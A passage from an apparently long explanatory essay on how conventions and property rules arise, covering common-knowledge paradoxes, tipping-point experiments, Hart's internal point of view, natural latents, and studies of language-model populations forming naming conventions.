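
If it did, Joanna has heard nothing and will choose A. For Lizzi, choosing B is worth at most

−4z + 2(1 − z) ≈ −1.02

and choosing A is worth 0. So she chooses A, even though she knows that it's a B day. If Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more, she faces the same odds about Lizzi and also chooses A. The argument then repeats for two messages, three messages and every number after that. On a typical B day the computers exchange about a hundred messages before one goes missing, and both players still choose A.

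Oddly, they would do better with a worse messaging system, one that sent a single message and no confirmations. Lizzi could then choose B after sending the message, and Joanna could choose B if it arrived. On a B day, Lizzi would expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, and neither player could gain by doing anything else. The AI researcher Abram Demski makes this point about a similar problem in *contra common knowledge*. Demski argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, because the slightest doubt about whether it exists destroys it, and that people can usually manage with something weaker. Each person need only think it at least, say, 99 per cent likely that the others know, at least 99 per cent likely that the others think so too, and so on. A single message that gets through achieves this. With automatic confirmations, whoever sent the last message thinks it slightly more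 likely than not that it never arrived.

The game also assumes more about the players than it appears to. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) discusses two generals who must attack together and can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. The standard argument implies that they should never attack, however often the messenger gets through. Lederman finds it absurd that they would still hold back after seventeen messages. He traces the result to the assumption that the generals' rationality is common knowledge (strictly, common belief). Without that assumption, a general can reason that any sensible person who had received three messages would attack, and so decide to attack too. Lederman cites several experiments in which many people coordinate after a limited number of messages.

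Rubinstein's game shows that what people know about each other can change their behaviour even when the facts they are trying to act on stay the same, which redundancy doesn't capture. But the game doesn't show that a village needs full common knowledge to have property.

In practice people seem to take a shortcut. De Freitas and colleagues had participants read about pairs such as Edward and Sally, neighbours who see a car crash in each other's presence. Participants were 88 per cent confident that the characters knew about the event, and 73 per cent confident in statements with six layers of one person knowing what the other knows. In a second study, participants watched videos, such as one of two security guards seeing someone spill coffee, and then judged a claim with 18 layers, far more than anyone can keep in mind. When the characters witnessed the event in full view of each other,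 89.5 per cent of participants agreed with the claim, compared with 17.5 per cent when each character watched from hiding.

People evidently treat a public event as settling the matter for everyone who was there, rather than working through the layers one by one. This may be why the travellers on Yap presented new stone disks at a gathering instead of telling the neighbours one at a time. People also make mistakes in both directions. In the second study, they gave layered beliefs about 30 to 36 per cent confidence when the characters had only private knowledge and the right answer was zero.

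### Changing a convention from inside

If people follow a convention because they expect others to, changing what some people do should change what the rest do. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own choice and their partner's, and nobody knew how big the group was.

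Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then brought in confederates, who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. The confederates made up between 15 and 35 per cent of the group.

| Share of confederates | Groups | Result among the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% (the largest was 21%) | 5 | The old name survived, and on average 6% were using the new one at the end |
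| 25% to 31% | 5 | The new name won a majority in every group, with between 72% and 100% using it |

Confederates failed in one group but succeeded in another that had just one more of them. The result is strong evidence for the graph in which people respond to one another. If a hidden common cause had produced the names, as temperature produces the readings on a set of thermometers, tampering with a quarter of the group would not have changed the others.

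In the model that Centola and colleagues use, a quarter of the population can win over the other three quarters. People choose the name with the best prospects, judging by the 12 or so recent encounters they remember. Suppose that a person switches if more than half of their last 12 partners used the new name. By chance, this happens about once in 1,500 times when 15 per cent of people use the new name, and about once in 70 times when 25 per cent do. Each switch makes the next more likely, and the confederates never switch back. For a large population, the tipping point in the model is 24.3 per cent.

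Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent isn't a universal figure. Other researchers had suggested thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent, and in this model the threshold rises as people's memories get longer, though it stays well below half. The experiment was also small, and its players could abandon a name unusually easily because they didn't care what a stranger's face was called. A group of language models can tip in much the same way. Ann, however, cares a great deal about her field and has ways to defend it that the players lacked. If a quarter of the villagers began to treat it as Ben's, she would object, produce the deed and perhaps go to court.

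While a group is tipping, the convention is also a poor natural latent. One person's choice of name is a good guide to everybody else's at the start and at the end, but when half of the group uses each name, a modeller who sees one choice learns almost nothing about which name is more common. A modeller who used only data from before the confederates arrived would have found an excellent latent and no sign of how fragile it was.

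### People who know how others classify them

Some concepts change the people they describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a *looping effect*. Unlike quarks, people can find out how others classify them and behave differently as a result. Experts may then revise the classification to fit the new behaviour, which changes people again.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. In the 1970s, after a few sensational cases, psychiatrists began to diagnose this condition, which had been very rare. By Hacking's account, more and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. The first patients had two or three personalities each, and within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists came to expect large numbers of personalities.

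Bacteria also change when doctors classify them as dangerous and treat them with antibiotics. They change because the drugs kill some of them and not others, which would happen whatever the doctors called them. Looping, by contrast, works partly through a patient's awareness of the diagnosis.

Something similar may happen with adulthood. A society that counts 18-year-olds as adults lets them rent flats and expects them to pay on time, and some of them presumably become more responsible because of it. If voters notice how well 18-year-olds cope, they might lower the age to 17. The word "adult" would stay the same, but the people it covers and their typical behaviour would change.

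The link between the latent and the observables drifts over time. A rule that identified adults by their conduct in 1950 may work badly on their grandchildren, so pooling the two generations can mislead a modeller, as pooling villages with opposite boundary stones did. The drift is harder to predict than a change in the weather because it depends partly on what people believe about the category, and a published forecast can change those beliefs and therefore the drift itself.

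### A thing known only through depictions

A variable can predict a great deal without being any particular object. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of a strange object, which they call a squirgle. No squirgle exists outside the video, but a viewer can still recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will reappear when it turns, and discover a scratch they had missed. The concept is useful because the images are much easier to predict as views of one object. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, since the books and films exist in the physical world but the boy they depict doesn't.

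Wentworth and Lorell use the comparison to explain human values, which they think people learn about through the reward signals in their own brains. The comparison also fits Ann's ownership of the field, which people see only through depictions such as Ben's detour, the miller's payment and the entry in the register.

The essay's test for telling a change in the squirgle from a change in someone's beliefs about it also applies to property. If the earlier images consistently show one squirgle and the later ones another, the squirgle changed. If a viewer notices a feathery patch and then finds it in the old images too, only the viewer's beliefs changed. If the village's records name Ann as the field's owner up to June and Ben from July, she probably sold it to him. If an old deed turns up with Ben's name on it, the modeller may have been wrong about the field all along.

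One reader objected that the essay never uses the word "author", though Harry Potter's recurrence makes no sense unless somebody wrote the books. This is a good objection, and it points to how institutions differ from Harry Potter. J. K. Rowling could have finished the series without a single reader, but in the village, the people who look at the depictions also make them. Ben sees the miller pay Ann, so he leads his cows around her field, and the clerk sees him do it. Fan fiction writers do something like this with Harry, but the original books don't change to match.

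Claims about institutions can also be checked against facts that a story doesn't have. If the books contradict each other about Harry, there is no real boy to check them against. But even though everyone who handled the forged ten-euro note treated it as money, a clerk at the central bank could still prove from its serial number that a forger had made it.

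## What can an AI that models the practice from outside recover, and what can it miss?

Suppose an AI system watches Ann's village without already knowing what an owner or a promise is. The clerk at the central bank, by contrast, knew what a banknote was before checking the serial number. The system tracks the position of every person, cow and sack of barley, and the vibrations in the air when anyone speaks. It predicts all of these far better than a villager could. Its model has millions of variables, none of them labelled "owner" or "promise". We can use the translation theorem to work out whether the model must still encode the fact that Ann owns the field.

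### From millions of variables to one owner

The example again has two groups of 25 villagers, each of whom makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, and each group's conduct is treated as one observable. S is the owner, and V is whichever of the AI's variables explain what the two groups' conduct has in common.

1. Either group's conduct reveals S almost perfectly, leaving about 0.000004 bits of uncertainty.
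2. If V explains everything that the groups' conduct has in common, V is a mediator.
3. By the theorem, a mediator determines anything that each observable reveals by itself.
4. So V determines S almost perfectly. If V leaves δ bits of the groups' common behaviour unexplained, then

H(S | V) ≤ δ + 2 × 0.000004 bits

Each state of the AI's variables therefore corresponds to one household, with rare exceptions. V might describe the firing of neurons in the villagers' brains, or something for which we have no name. It must also include the weather and the market days, because both groups respond to them. The argument still holds, because it needs each group to reveal the owner but doesn't need the owner to explain everything else.

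Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires both modellers to make the same predictions about the observables. An AI that tracks every cow will probably break this assumption. It might notice, for instance, that six people in one group misheard the news of a sale. But we can avoid comparing its probabilities with ours by replacing S with "whom most of the first group treat as the owner", which the first group's conduct reveals exactly. If the AI also expects the second group to agree with the first nearly always, redundancy holds by the AI's own probabilities, and the theorem applies within its model. This fails only if the AI expects the groups to disagree often, in which case we and the AI really disagree about the village.

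The two modellers must also divide the data in the same way. A model of the village as one cloud of particles has no observables to compare until someone separates the particles in one group of villagers from those in the other. Separating people seems easy enough, but dividing the data for a promise would be harder, because the modeller would have to know which two people to look at.

Even when all the assumptions hold, nobody has yet found the function that turns V into S. Entropy doesn't measure how much work it takes to extract information. A large number determines its prime factors, so their entropy is zero once the number is known, but finding them may still be hopelessly slow. If its designers found a variable in the AI that mediates between the groups' verdicts and can be recovered from either one alone, that variable would be equivalent to ownership, but the theorem gives them no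 method for finding it.

An AI that found the latent for ownership from outside would then have to match it with a word. A reader of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objects that agents in the real world have a "fractal of latents" and that people trying to understand one another want to ignore nearly all of them. A village also has latents for who is related to whom, who has quarrelled and which lane floods in March, and mediation and redundancy don't pick out ownership as the one a tax clerk needs.

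### Martians on Wall Street

The theorem's guarantee becomes almost trivial for a perfect simulation. Suppose the AI computes the whole day from the position and motion of every particle at dawn, with no quantum randomness. The state at dawn settles what both groups do, so it is a mediator and determines the owner. But to find the owner from that state, someone would have to run the simulation until the miller paid for his barley, and then recognise the payment. If the AI is certain of the state at dawn, it is also certain what everybody will do. The two observables then share zero bits of information, and a constant satisfies both conditions. The theorem is informative only when the modeller considers more than one way the day might go.

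In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he calls the *intentional stance*. Robert Nozick had objected with a story about perfect predictors of this kind, Martians who understand people as completely as engineers understand a thermostat. They predict Wall Street particle by particle and know days ahead what the Dow Jones index will be. They never need the idea of a belief, so perhaps beliefs exist only for observers as limited as we are.

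Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have moved in countless other ways, or someone else could have made the call, and the market would have carried on the same way. Dennett compares this to how many different devices can fit an engine's spark plug socket. He writes that there are "societal sockets" too, and that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern.

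This pattern is very close to a natural latent. Suppose the broker either places the order or doesn't, with even odds, and has 1,024 equally likely ways of moving in each case. A record of his movements contains 11 bits, but the market responds to only one of them, whether he placed the order. Once we know that, the details of his movements don't help predict the market, so mediation holds. Both his movements and the exchange's books reveal whether he placed the order, so redundancy holds too. The Martians' record of his movements also mediates, but it fails redundancy by 10 bits, because nobody could reconstruct his movements from the books.

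The theorem therefore answers part of Dennett's complaint. The Martians' variables contain enough information to determine whether there was an order, but the Martians may not know that 1,024 different movements amount to the same order. They could learn this by simulating all 2,048 possibilities and grouping those with the same effect. The theorem guarantees that this grouping exists, but the Martians may not have made it, since they don't need it to predict what will actually happen on Tuesday.

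Conway's Game of Life shows the same gap. It has a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on comes on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, points out that someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. A person who applied the rule would predict every cell without error but might never suspect that a chess game was being played. Someone who did suspect it could guess the next move by asking what would be good for White, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

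Real AI systems can't simulate a village particle by particle, which is a reason to expect them to do better than the Martians. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries the information those predictions need. A system with unreliable inputs has another reason to represent natural latents, since it can recover them from any one input. If the AI can carry only one bit from the broker's movements to its forecast of the market, it should carry whether he placed the order. This is an expectation about efficient systems, not a theorem, and a system with spare capacity might still store the order mixed in with other information.

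Dennett also pointed out a flaw in his own story. He has a Martian compete with a human to predict what will follow a telephone call. The human hears Mrs Gardner tell her husband to pick up some wine and drive carefully, and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating many details, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away. But a Martian who competes with someone already treats that opponent as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concludes that the Martians might fail to apply the concepts of belief and desire to us but couldn't lack them altogether. If they bet money on the result, the Martian also understands something about promising to pay.

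An AI that only predicts might never make an agreement with anyone, so Dennett's argument doesn't show that it has a concept of promising.

### Two patterns in the same village

Dennett used compression as a test of whether a pattern is real. His examples were pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, and a picture has a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

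Ownership easily passes this test. Suppose 30 villagers each treat each of 30 fields as either Ann's or Ben's. That makes 900 dots, of which 5 per cent are mistakes. Naming the owners of the fields takes 30 bits, and an efficient list of the mistakes takes about 900 × 0.286 = 258 more. The total is about 288 bits, less than a third of the 900 bits needed to list every dot.

But passing the test is much easier than being a natural latent, and Dennett accepts that the same data can contain two real patterns that conflict. In his example, Brown and Jones attribute different sets of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their predictions sometimes differ, and each treats the failures as noise. If both predict well over the years, Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has found Ella's real beliefs. The natural latent theorem would rule this out only if Brown and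 Jones made the same predictions and had small errors, and they meet neither requirement. Two modellers could be in the same position over who owns a disputed field, if one tracks who is in the register and the other tracks who uses the land.

Most of the 288 bits list individual mistakes. A modeller who works with probabilities can replace that list with the statement that 5 per cent of the dots are wrong. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, says that he considers patterns in a single signal, and that the problem is easier for a whole statistical population. Anyone can model coin tosses by tossing a coin, but describing one particular run of 900 tosses will usually take 900 bits. Natural latents have a version for each approach, and the single-signal version needs no probabilities.

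### The same drink in a foreign bar

In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, the customer and the bartender both look for short programs that reproduce what they have seen. The essay represents each drink in the room as a string of bits, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. A computer produces drink xᵢ from a summary Λ, which is the same for every drink, and a string φᵢ of details peculiar to that one. The two conditions become statements about length:

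- *Mediation:* Λ and all the φᵢ together are about as short as any program of this form that produces every drink.
- *Redundancy:* for each drink, Λ and φᵢ together are about as short as any program of this form that produces that drink alone.

Suppose that eight glasses contain the same cocktail, that the recipe takes 1,000 bits to describe, and that the details of each glass take another 200. Λ satisfies both mediation and redundancy if it contains the recipe and nothing else. Describing all eight glasses then takes 1,000 + 8 × 200 = 2,600 bits. If Λ were empty, each φᵢ would have to repeat the recipe and the total would be 9,600 bits, so mediation would fail. If Λ contained the recipe plus 300 bits about a different cocktail, a program for one glass would take 1,500 bits when 1,200 would be enough, so redundancy would fail.

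As in the earlier theorem, if one summary satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, a short program can compute the second from the first. When the customer's and bartender's summaries each satisfy both conditions, short programs can translate each summary into the other. The bartender can then mix a new drink from his own summary, and it will also fit the customer's.

If a customer sorts drinks by colour and the bartender sorts them by strength, the customer might point at a blue drink and get a pink one with the same amount of alcohol. The essay proposes that both look for a sorting in which the drinks within each group have a natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information. At most one sorting can satisfy this, because any two drinks that share information have to go in the same group. If such a sorting exists and both people look for it, they will arrive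 at the same groups.

The customer and the AI don't need to agree on how likely anything is, which removes an assumption that a very accurate AI would probably violate. But both must have observed the same drinks, which the essay calls its "most egregious simplification". They must also use the same computer, or accept longer programs to allow for the difference. No general method can find the shortest program for every string, so a real customer or AI could only approximate the procedure.

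A reviewer of the essay found the mathematics interesting but noted that the essay contains no rigorous example of a natural latent. The reviewer suggested building one by choosing a complicated program and feeding it long random strings, and guessed that the program would be a natural latent over the outputs. The reviewer also thought that real categories depend partly on what people care about. A customer who never drinks alcohol cares a great deal whether a beer is alcohol-free, even if the two kinds of beer look alike and their descriptions differ by only a few bits. An AI looking for the shortest description might treat that difference as a minor detail.

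After the right drink arrives, the customer still has to pay for it. An observer could learn the categories perfectly, and learn that customers who drink usually hand over money, without thinking that anybody owed anything.

### A sign that cars will stop

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a distinction of this kind central to *The Concept of Law* (1961). *Three Concepts of Law* (Slattery, 1998) retells his example of an observer who sits beside a traffic light, records what happens, and soon learns that cars nearly always stop when the light turns red. The observer treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, as thunder is a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal *to* stop and use the rule to guide what they do and to criticise anyone who drives on.

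Hart called the drivers' attitude the *internal point of view*. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) argues that Hart meant accepting a rule as a standard of conduct, not how things look to insiders, as many readers have assumed. An insider may not accept the rules. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who has lived under the law all his life but wants to know it only so that he can avoid punishment, and his point of view is external. Shapiro also distinguishes external observers who record only behaviour from those who ask what the people they study think.

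| | What a red light is to them | If a driver ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who accepts the rule | A signal to stop | She criticises him and thinks she is right to |
| Holmes's bad man | A warning that he could be fined | He wonders whether the police saw |
| Observer of behaviour only | A sign that cars will stop | She slightly lowers her estimate of how often they do |
| Observer who also studies attitudes | A sign that drivers think they must stop | She notes that other drivers think he did wrong |

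Of these four, only the driver who accepts the rule is a participant. Accepting a rule doesn't require thinking it morally good. On Hart's account, a judge may accept the law out of habit or to earn a salary. For Shapiro, accepting a rule is a commitment to follow it, to criticise people who break it, not to object when others criticise them, and to use words such as "ought" and "wrong".

Most of this shows in behaviour, so an outside modeller can look for it. Slattery describes a village where nearly everyone goes to the tavern on Saturday night and to church on Sunday morning. Attendance is the same at both, but only churchgoing is a rule, because villagers criticise people who miss church and not people who miss the tavern. Suppose that villagers complain about 90 per cent of absences if there is a rule and 5 per cent if there is only a habit, and that an observer starts with even odds.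 Seeing how people respond to one absence reduces the observer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.38 on average. If nobody is ever absent, the observer can't learn from attendance whether there is a rule or only a habit, even after years of watching.

A modeller who wants to recover a rule should therefore include complaints, excuses and apologies among the observables. Baurmann (2009) gives a further reason in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?* He splits acceptance of a rule into wanting others to follow it and wanting to follow it oneself. Ben might want everyone else to keep off other people's fields but be willing to graze his cows on Ann's at night. His complaints about trespassers would reveal the rule better than his conduct would.

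### Is it enough to describe the rule?

Some people think that prediction covers everything of practical interest. Holmes and the earlier English jurist John Austin explained legal duties by the punishments for breaching them. *Hart on Austin and the Realists* (2019), a set of notes for a philosophy class, defends this approach using property tax in Los Angeles County. A payment is officially due on 1 February, but the county adds no penalty until after 10 April, so for nearly everyone it is really due on 10 April.

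A model trained only on the dates of payments might well find the April deadline but not the February one. A model that also covered the county's letters would have to include both dates. The notes concede that Hart has the stronger argument about rules that give people powers, such as the rules for making a contract. Someone who gets these rules wrong usually fails to make a contract but isn't punished, and a theory based on penalties has difficulty explaining what went wrong.

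Slattery doubts that watching from outside is enough even to learn what most rules require. Suppose Marc offers Jeanette a drink in the tavern and she refuses. She might be rebuking his manners or flirting, or she might have come to think that drinking is wrong, or have had what the village regards as enough. Slattery argues that an anthropologist could tell these apart only by imagining the exchange as Marc and Jeanette see it, though the anthropologist need not regard herself as bound by the village's rules.

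This argument is strong against an observer who ignores what people think, but weaker against an AI that models their thoughts. The four explanations predict different behaviour. If Jeanette thinks drinking is wrong, she will refuse everyone, and if she is flirting, she may accept Marc's second offer. An AI could represent her reasons as variables in its model and update them as the evening went on. This could fairly be called imagining her point of view. If so, Slattery is right about what the AI must do, but the AI can still do it from outside. A system trained on human writing also starts with far more information than the observer at the traffic light, because people constantly write about what they and others ought to do.

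Baurmann thinks such a description is all a social scientist needs. He distinguishes a statement that describes a norm, such as "the villagers hold that Ben must keep off", from one that expresses it, such as "Ben must keep off". The first can be factually true or false, whatever the speaker thinks of the norm. In his view, for an empirical science, a rule exists in the world only through people's beliefs and wishes about how to behave.

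Slattery's case of a puzzled judge shows where describing a legal practice is not enough. A by-law forbids people to "fenester" in the park, and nobody is sure what the word means. A citizen can try to predict how the courts will rule, and a lower court can try to predict how a higher one will. But a judge on the highest court can't settle the case by predicting her own decision. Even if an AI correctly told her that she would rule against the defendant, she would still need a reason to do so, which the forecast doesn't supply.

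We might want a model of the village to predict what people do, describe what they take the rules to require, or treat those requirements as binding. A natural latent can help with prediction whenever it explains the behaviour. It can also help describe the rules if the observables include how people judge one another as well as how they act. It can't make a modeller treat the rules as binding, because two modellers can have the same latent and use it differently. If Ben's cows turn up in Ann's field, the AI may conclude that Ben has made a mistake, or that Ann has sold him the land. A villager can draw the same conclusions, but if there was no sale she will also think that Ben should take his cows away and apologise.

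Shapiro explains that, for Hart, someone who calls a law valid is expressing acceptance of the rules behind it, much as an umpire does by calling "out", rather than reporting a fact. An AI could then have all the information about the field and still lack the attitude that a villager expresses by saying that Ben must keep off. Shapiro warns that this is only one theory of what such statements mean. If there are also facts about what people really ought to do, an AI might miss those, but so might the villagers. Suppose they all agree that a widow must give up her land, act on this, and scold any widow who resists. A modeller could recover the rule from any group of them, but their agreement wouldn't show that she ought to give it up.

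## What have experiments shown about AI systems learning or forming conventions?

Programs can already learn some rules by watching others follow them, though in simpler settings than Ann's village. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), software agents earn rewards by eating apples in a small simulated world. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory, but nothing physically keeps the others out.

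Three experienced agents followed five rules. One forbade stepping onto a square with apples in someone else's territory, another required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent dirty, and a third required farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. A newcomer then joined them for 300 steps, with 68 candidate rules to consider and little confidence in any of them.

### Learning rules by assuming that they are shared

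The newcomer assumes that the others all know one set of rules and mostly keep to it while pursuing their own interests. It can then learn from behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. It updates its confidence in each candidate rule ν by Bayes' rule:

P(ν | action) ∝ P(action | ν) · P(ν)

To find P(action | ν), the newcomer estimates Q, the reward that an agent could expect from each action if breaking ν had a cost. It assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the better action:

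P(action | ν) ∝ exp(Q(action))

Suppose a short cut across Ann's field is worth 1 unit to Ben, and breaking a rule against trespass is worth minus 3 to him. By this formula, he goes around the field 27 per cent of the time if there is no rule and 88 per cent of the time if there is one. Each detour a newcomer sees therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 3.3, so five detours raise the newcomer's confidence in the rule from 5 per cent to 95 per cent.

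Because the newcomer assumes that rules are shared, it can treat the practice as a single variable and count detours by five different people as evidence about it. If each villager might have a private rule, the newcomer would be only 15 per cent sure about any of the five after seeing one detour by each, and would have learned nothing about a sixth. Assuming shared rules doesn't reveal statuses, such as who owns a territory. In the simulation the newcomer could see whose territory was whose, and had to learn only what agents may do there. In the villages with boundary stones, it would also have had to work out which side the owner was on.

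The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits from rewards and punishments take millions. It did worst on the farmer's duty to pay, and on average it ended up only about 40 per cent confident that the duty existed. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude there was no such duty.

It also accepted too many rules. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real ones, but only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly four true rules and nine false ones. One false rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. No agent had ever moved in those conditions, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. The agents also never criticised or punished one another. Complaints would have helped it tell rules from habits, as they help an observer to tell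 churchgoing from a habit of visiting the tavern.

In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But role-specific duties faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a novice had only one other agent in its own role to learn from.

Oldenburg and Tan also put three novices together with no experienced agent. The novices wrongly assumed at the start that they shared a set of rules. Each tried out rules it was unsure of, and the others took this as evidence that the rules existed. The assumption became true as the group came to agree on several rules, many of them useless.

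### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Groups of language models can form a convention of their own without being given a list of candidate rules. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using a *naming game* in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list, here of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each group had 24 agents, all running the same model. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and the instructions didn't mention a group.

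Groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each settled on one letter by round 15, where a round is 24 encounters. Groups running the older Llama 2 took longer. Agreement also formed among 200 agents, and when agents could choose from all 26 letters. No agent had to coordinate the others. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their first letter 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched their partner's, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had not. Agents therefore match more often on a letter that gets slightly ahead, and more of them switch to it.

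A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M over Q 5,079 times in 10,000, which is consistent with an even split, yet all 40 groups settled on M. The imbalance appears by the third encounter. After two failures, an agent that had switched from Q to M stayed with M 55 per cent of the time, but one that had switched from M to Q stayed with Q only 15 per cent of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias* because testing one agent's first choice would not reveal it.

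They then added agents that always used the other letter, as Centola and colleagues had done with people, and looked for the smallest number of these agents that could overturn a settled convention.

| Model | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
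| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that initially agreed on Q drifted to M without any pressure. Claude's figures are close to the 25 per cent found in people. Its preference for M may be due to chance, since an unbiased process would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the numbers vary too much between them to predict what a current model would do.

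The bias affects whether the winning letter is a useful latent. Before a Claude group starts, an observer has about 0.93 bits of uncertainty about which letter will win, and seeing any one agent's final choice removes it. An observer of a Llama 3.1 group can predict that M will win from the model's name alone. The agents' choices then have almost no shared variation left to explain, so a variable for the group's convention does no better than a constant.

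### Bigger groups and fewer contacts

This happens more often as groups grow. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". They recorded how likely each model was to choose either word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Interaction sometimes strengthened an agent's initial preference, sometimes created one and sometimes reversed it. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

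A large group will only ever agree on one of the two words, although the other would serve it equally well, as Lewis's definition of a convention requires. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, conclude that agreement in such a group is not a norm, because similar communities must be able to end up with different norms. By their definition, the same game produces a norm in a small group but not in a large one.

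The result also depends on who meets whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks. With 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" beat "he" in every run when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won every run when each agent had only four fixed partners. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement. The network had a larger effect on how easily a minority could overturn a convention. In the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, committed agents had to make up 35 per cent of the population to overturn it if they occupied the least connected positions, 16 per cent if placed at random, and only 3 per cent if they occupied the hubs.

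In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found that agents can agree with their neighbours without agreeing as a population. They ran the game 432 times with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three neighbours. After about 200 encounters, a typical run was down to three letters or fewer, but only a minority of runs had settled on one. In tightly clustered networks, neighbours eventually matched about nine times in ten, while several letters survived in different clusters. Agents that linked two clusters did worst. The agents' choices fitted a rule of matching what partners had recently done better than a rule of repeating what had succeeded. People would behave this way if, as Lewis thought, they followed conventions because of what they expected of others.

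In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used three small open models and a different procedure. A listener sees its own list of words and a proposed word, then answers yes or no. Most groups of 150 reached agreement, but groups using one model, Phi-3, did not agree in the time allowed when the model's answers were least random. Phi-3 often said no to words it already had. This may be because the prompt asked "Do we add w to the list?", to which "no" is a sensible answer if the word is already there. The researchers did not test other wordings, which they acknowledge could change the figures.

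### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the original groups formed conventions spontaneously. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game in which the best move after a match is to repeat the same word. The agents might therefore be reproducing material about such games from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the matched word after each success, which makes further matches more likely.

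In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that narrowing the options is a standard part of the naming game and favours no particular word. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players would stick with its first successful letter, so different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

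The reply is convincing about the collective bias, since no textbook could have taught Llama 3.1 that M beats Q. The tests with committed agents also show that the other agents respond to what their partners do rather than follow a script. The reply is less convincing about why the agents try to match at all, because the instructions award points for matching and the models probably learned from text to seek points. Anagnou and Salge make a similar criticism, that the experiment shows language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form without one. But people also learn from text, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

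### A person and a model at the same table

If models picked up human conventions along with human language, they should easily form new ones with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with *tangrams*, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One partner described a figure so that the other could pick it out of ten, and they swapped roles after every turn. Each pair went through the ten figures five times. The first experiment had 109 human participants and used GPT-5.

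| Pair | Correct, first time through | Correct, later | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% (fifth time) | Fell from 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% (fourth time) | Fell from 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% (fifth time) | About 30 by the end |

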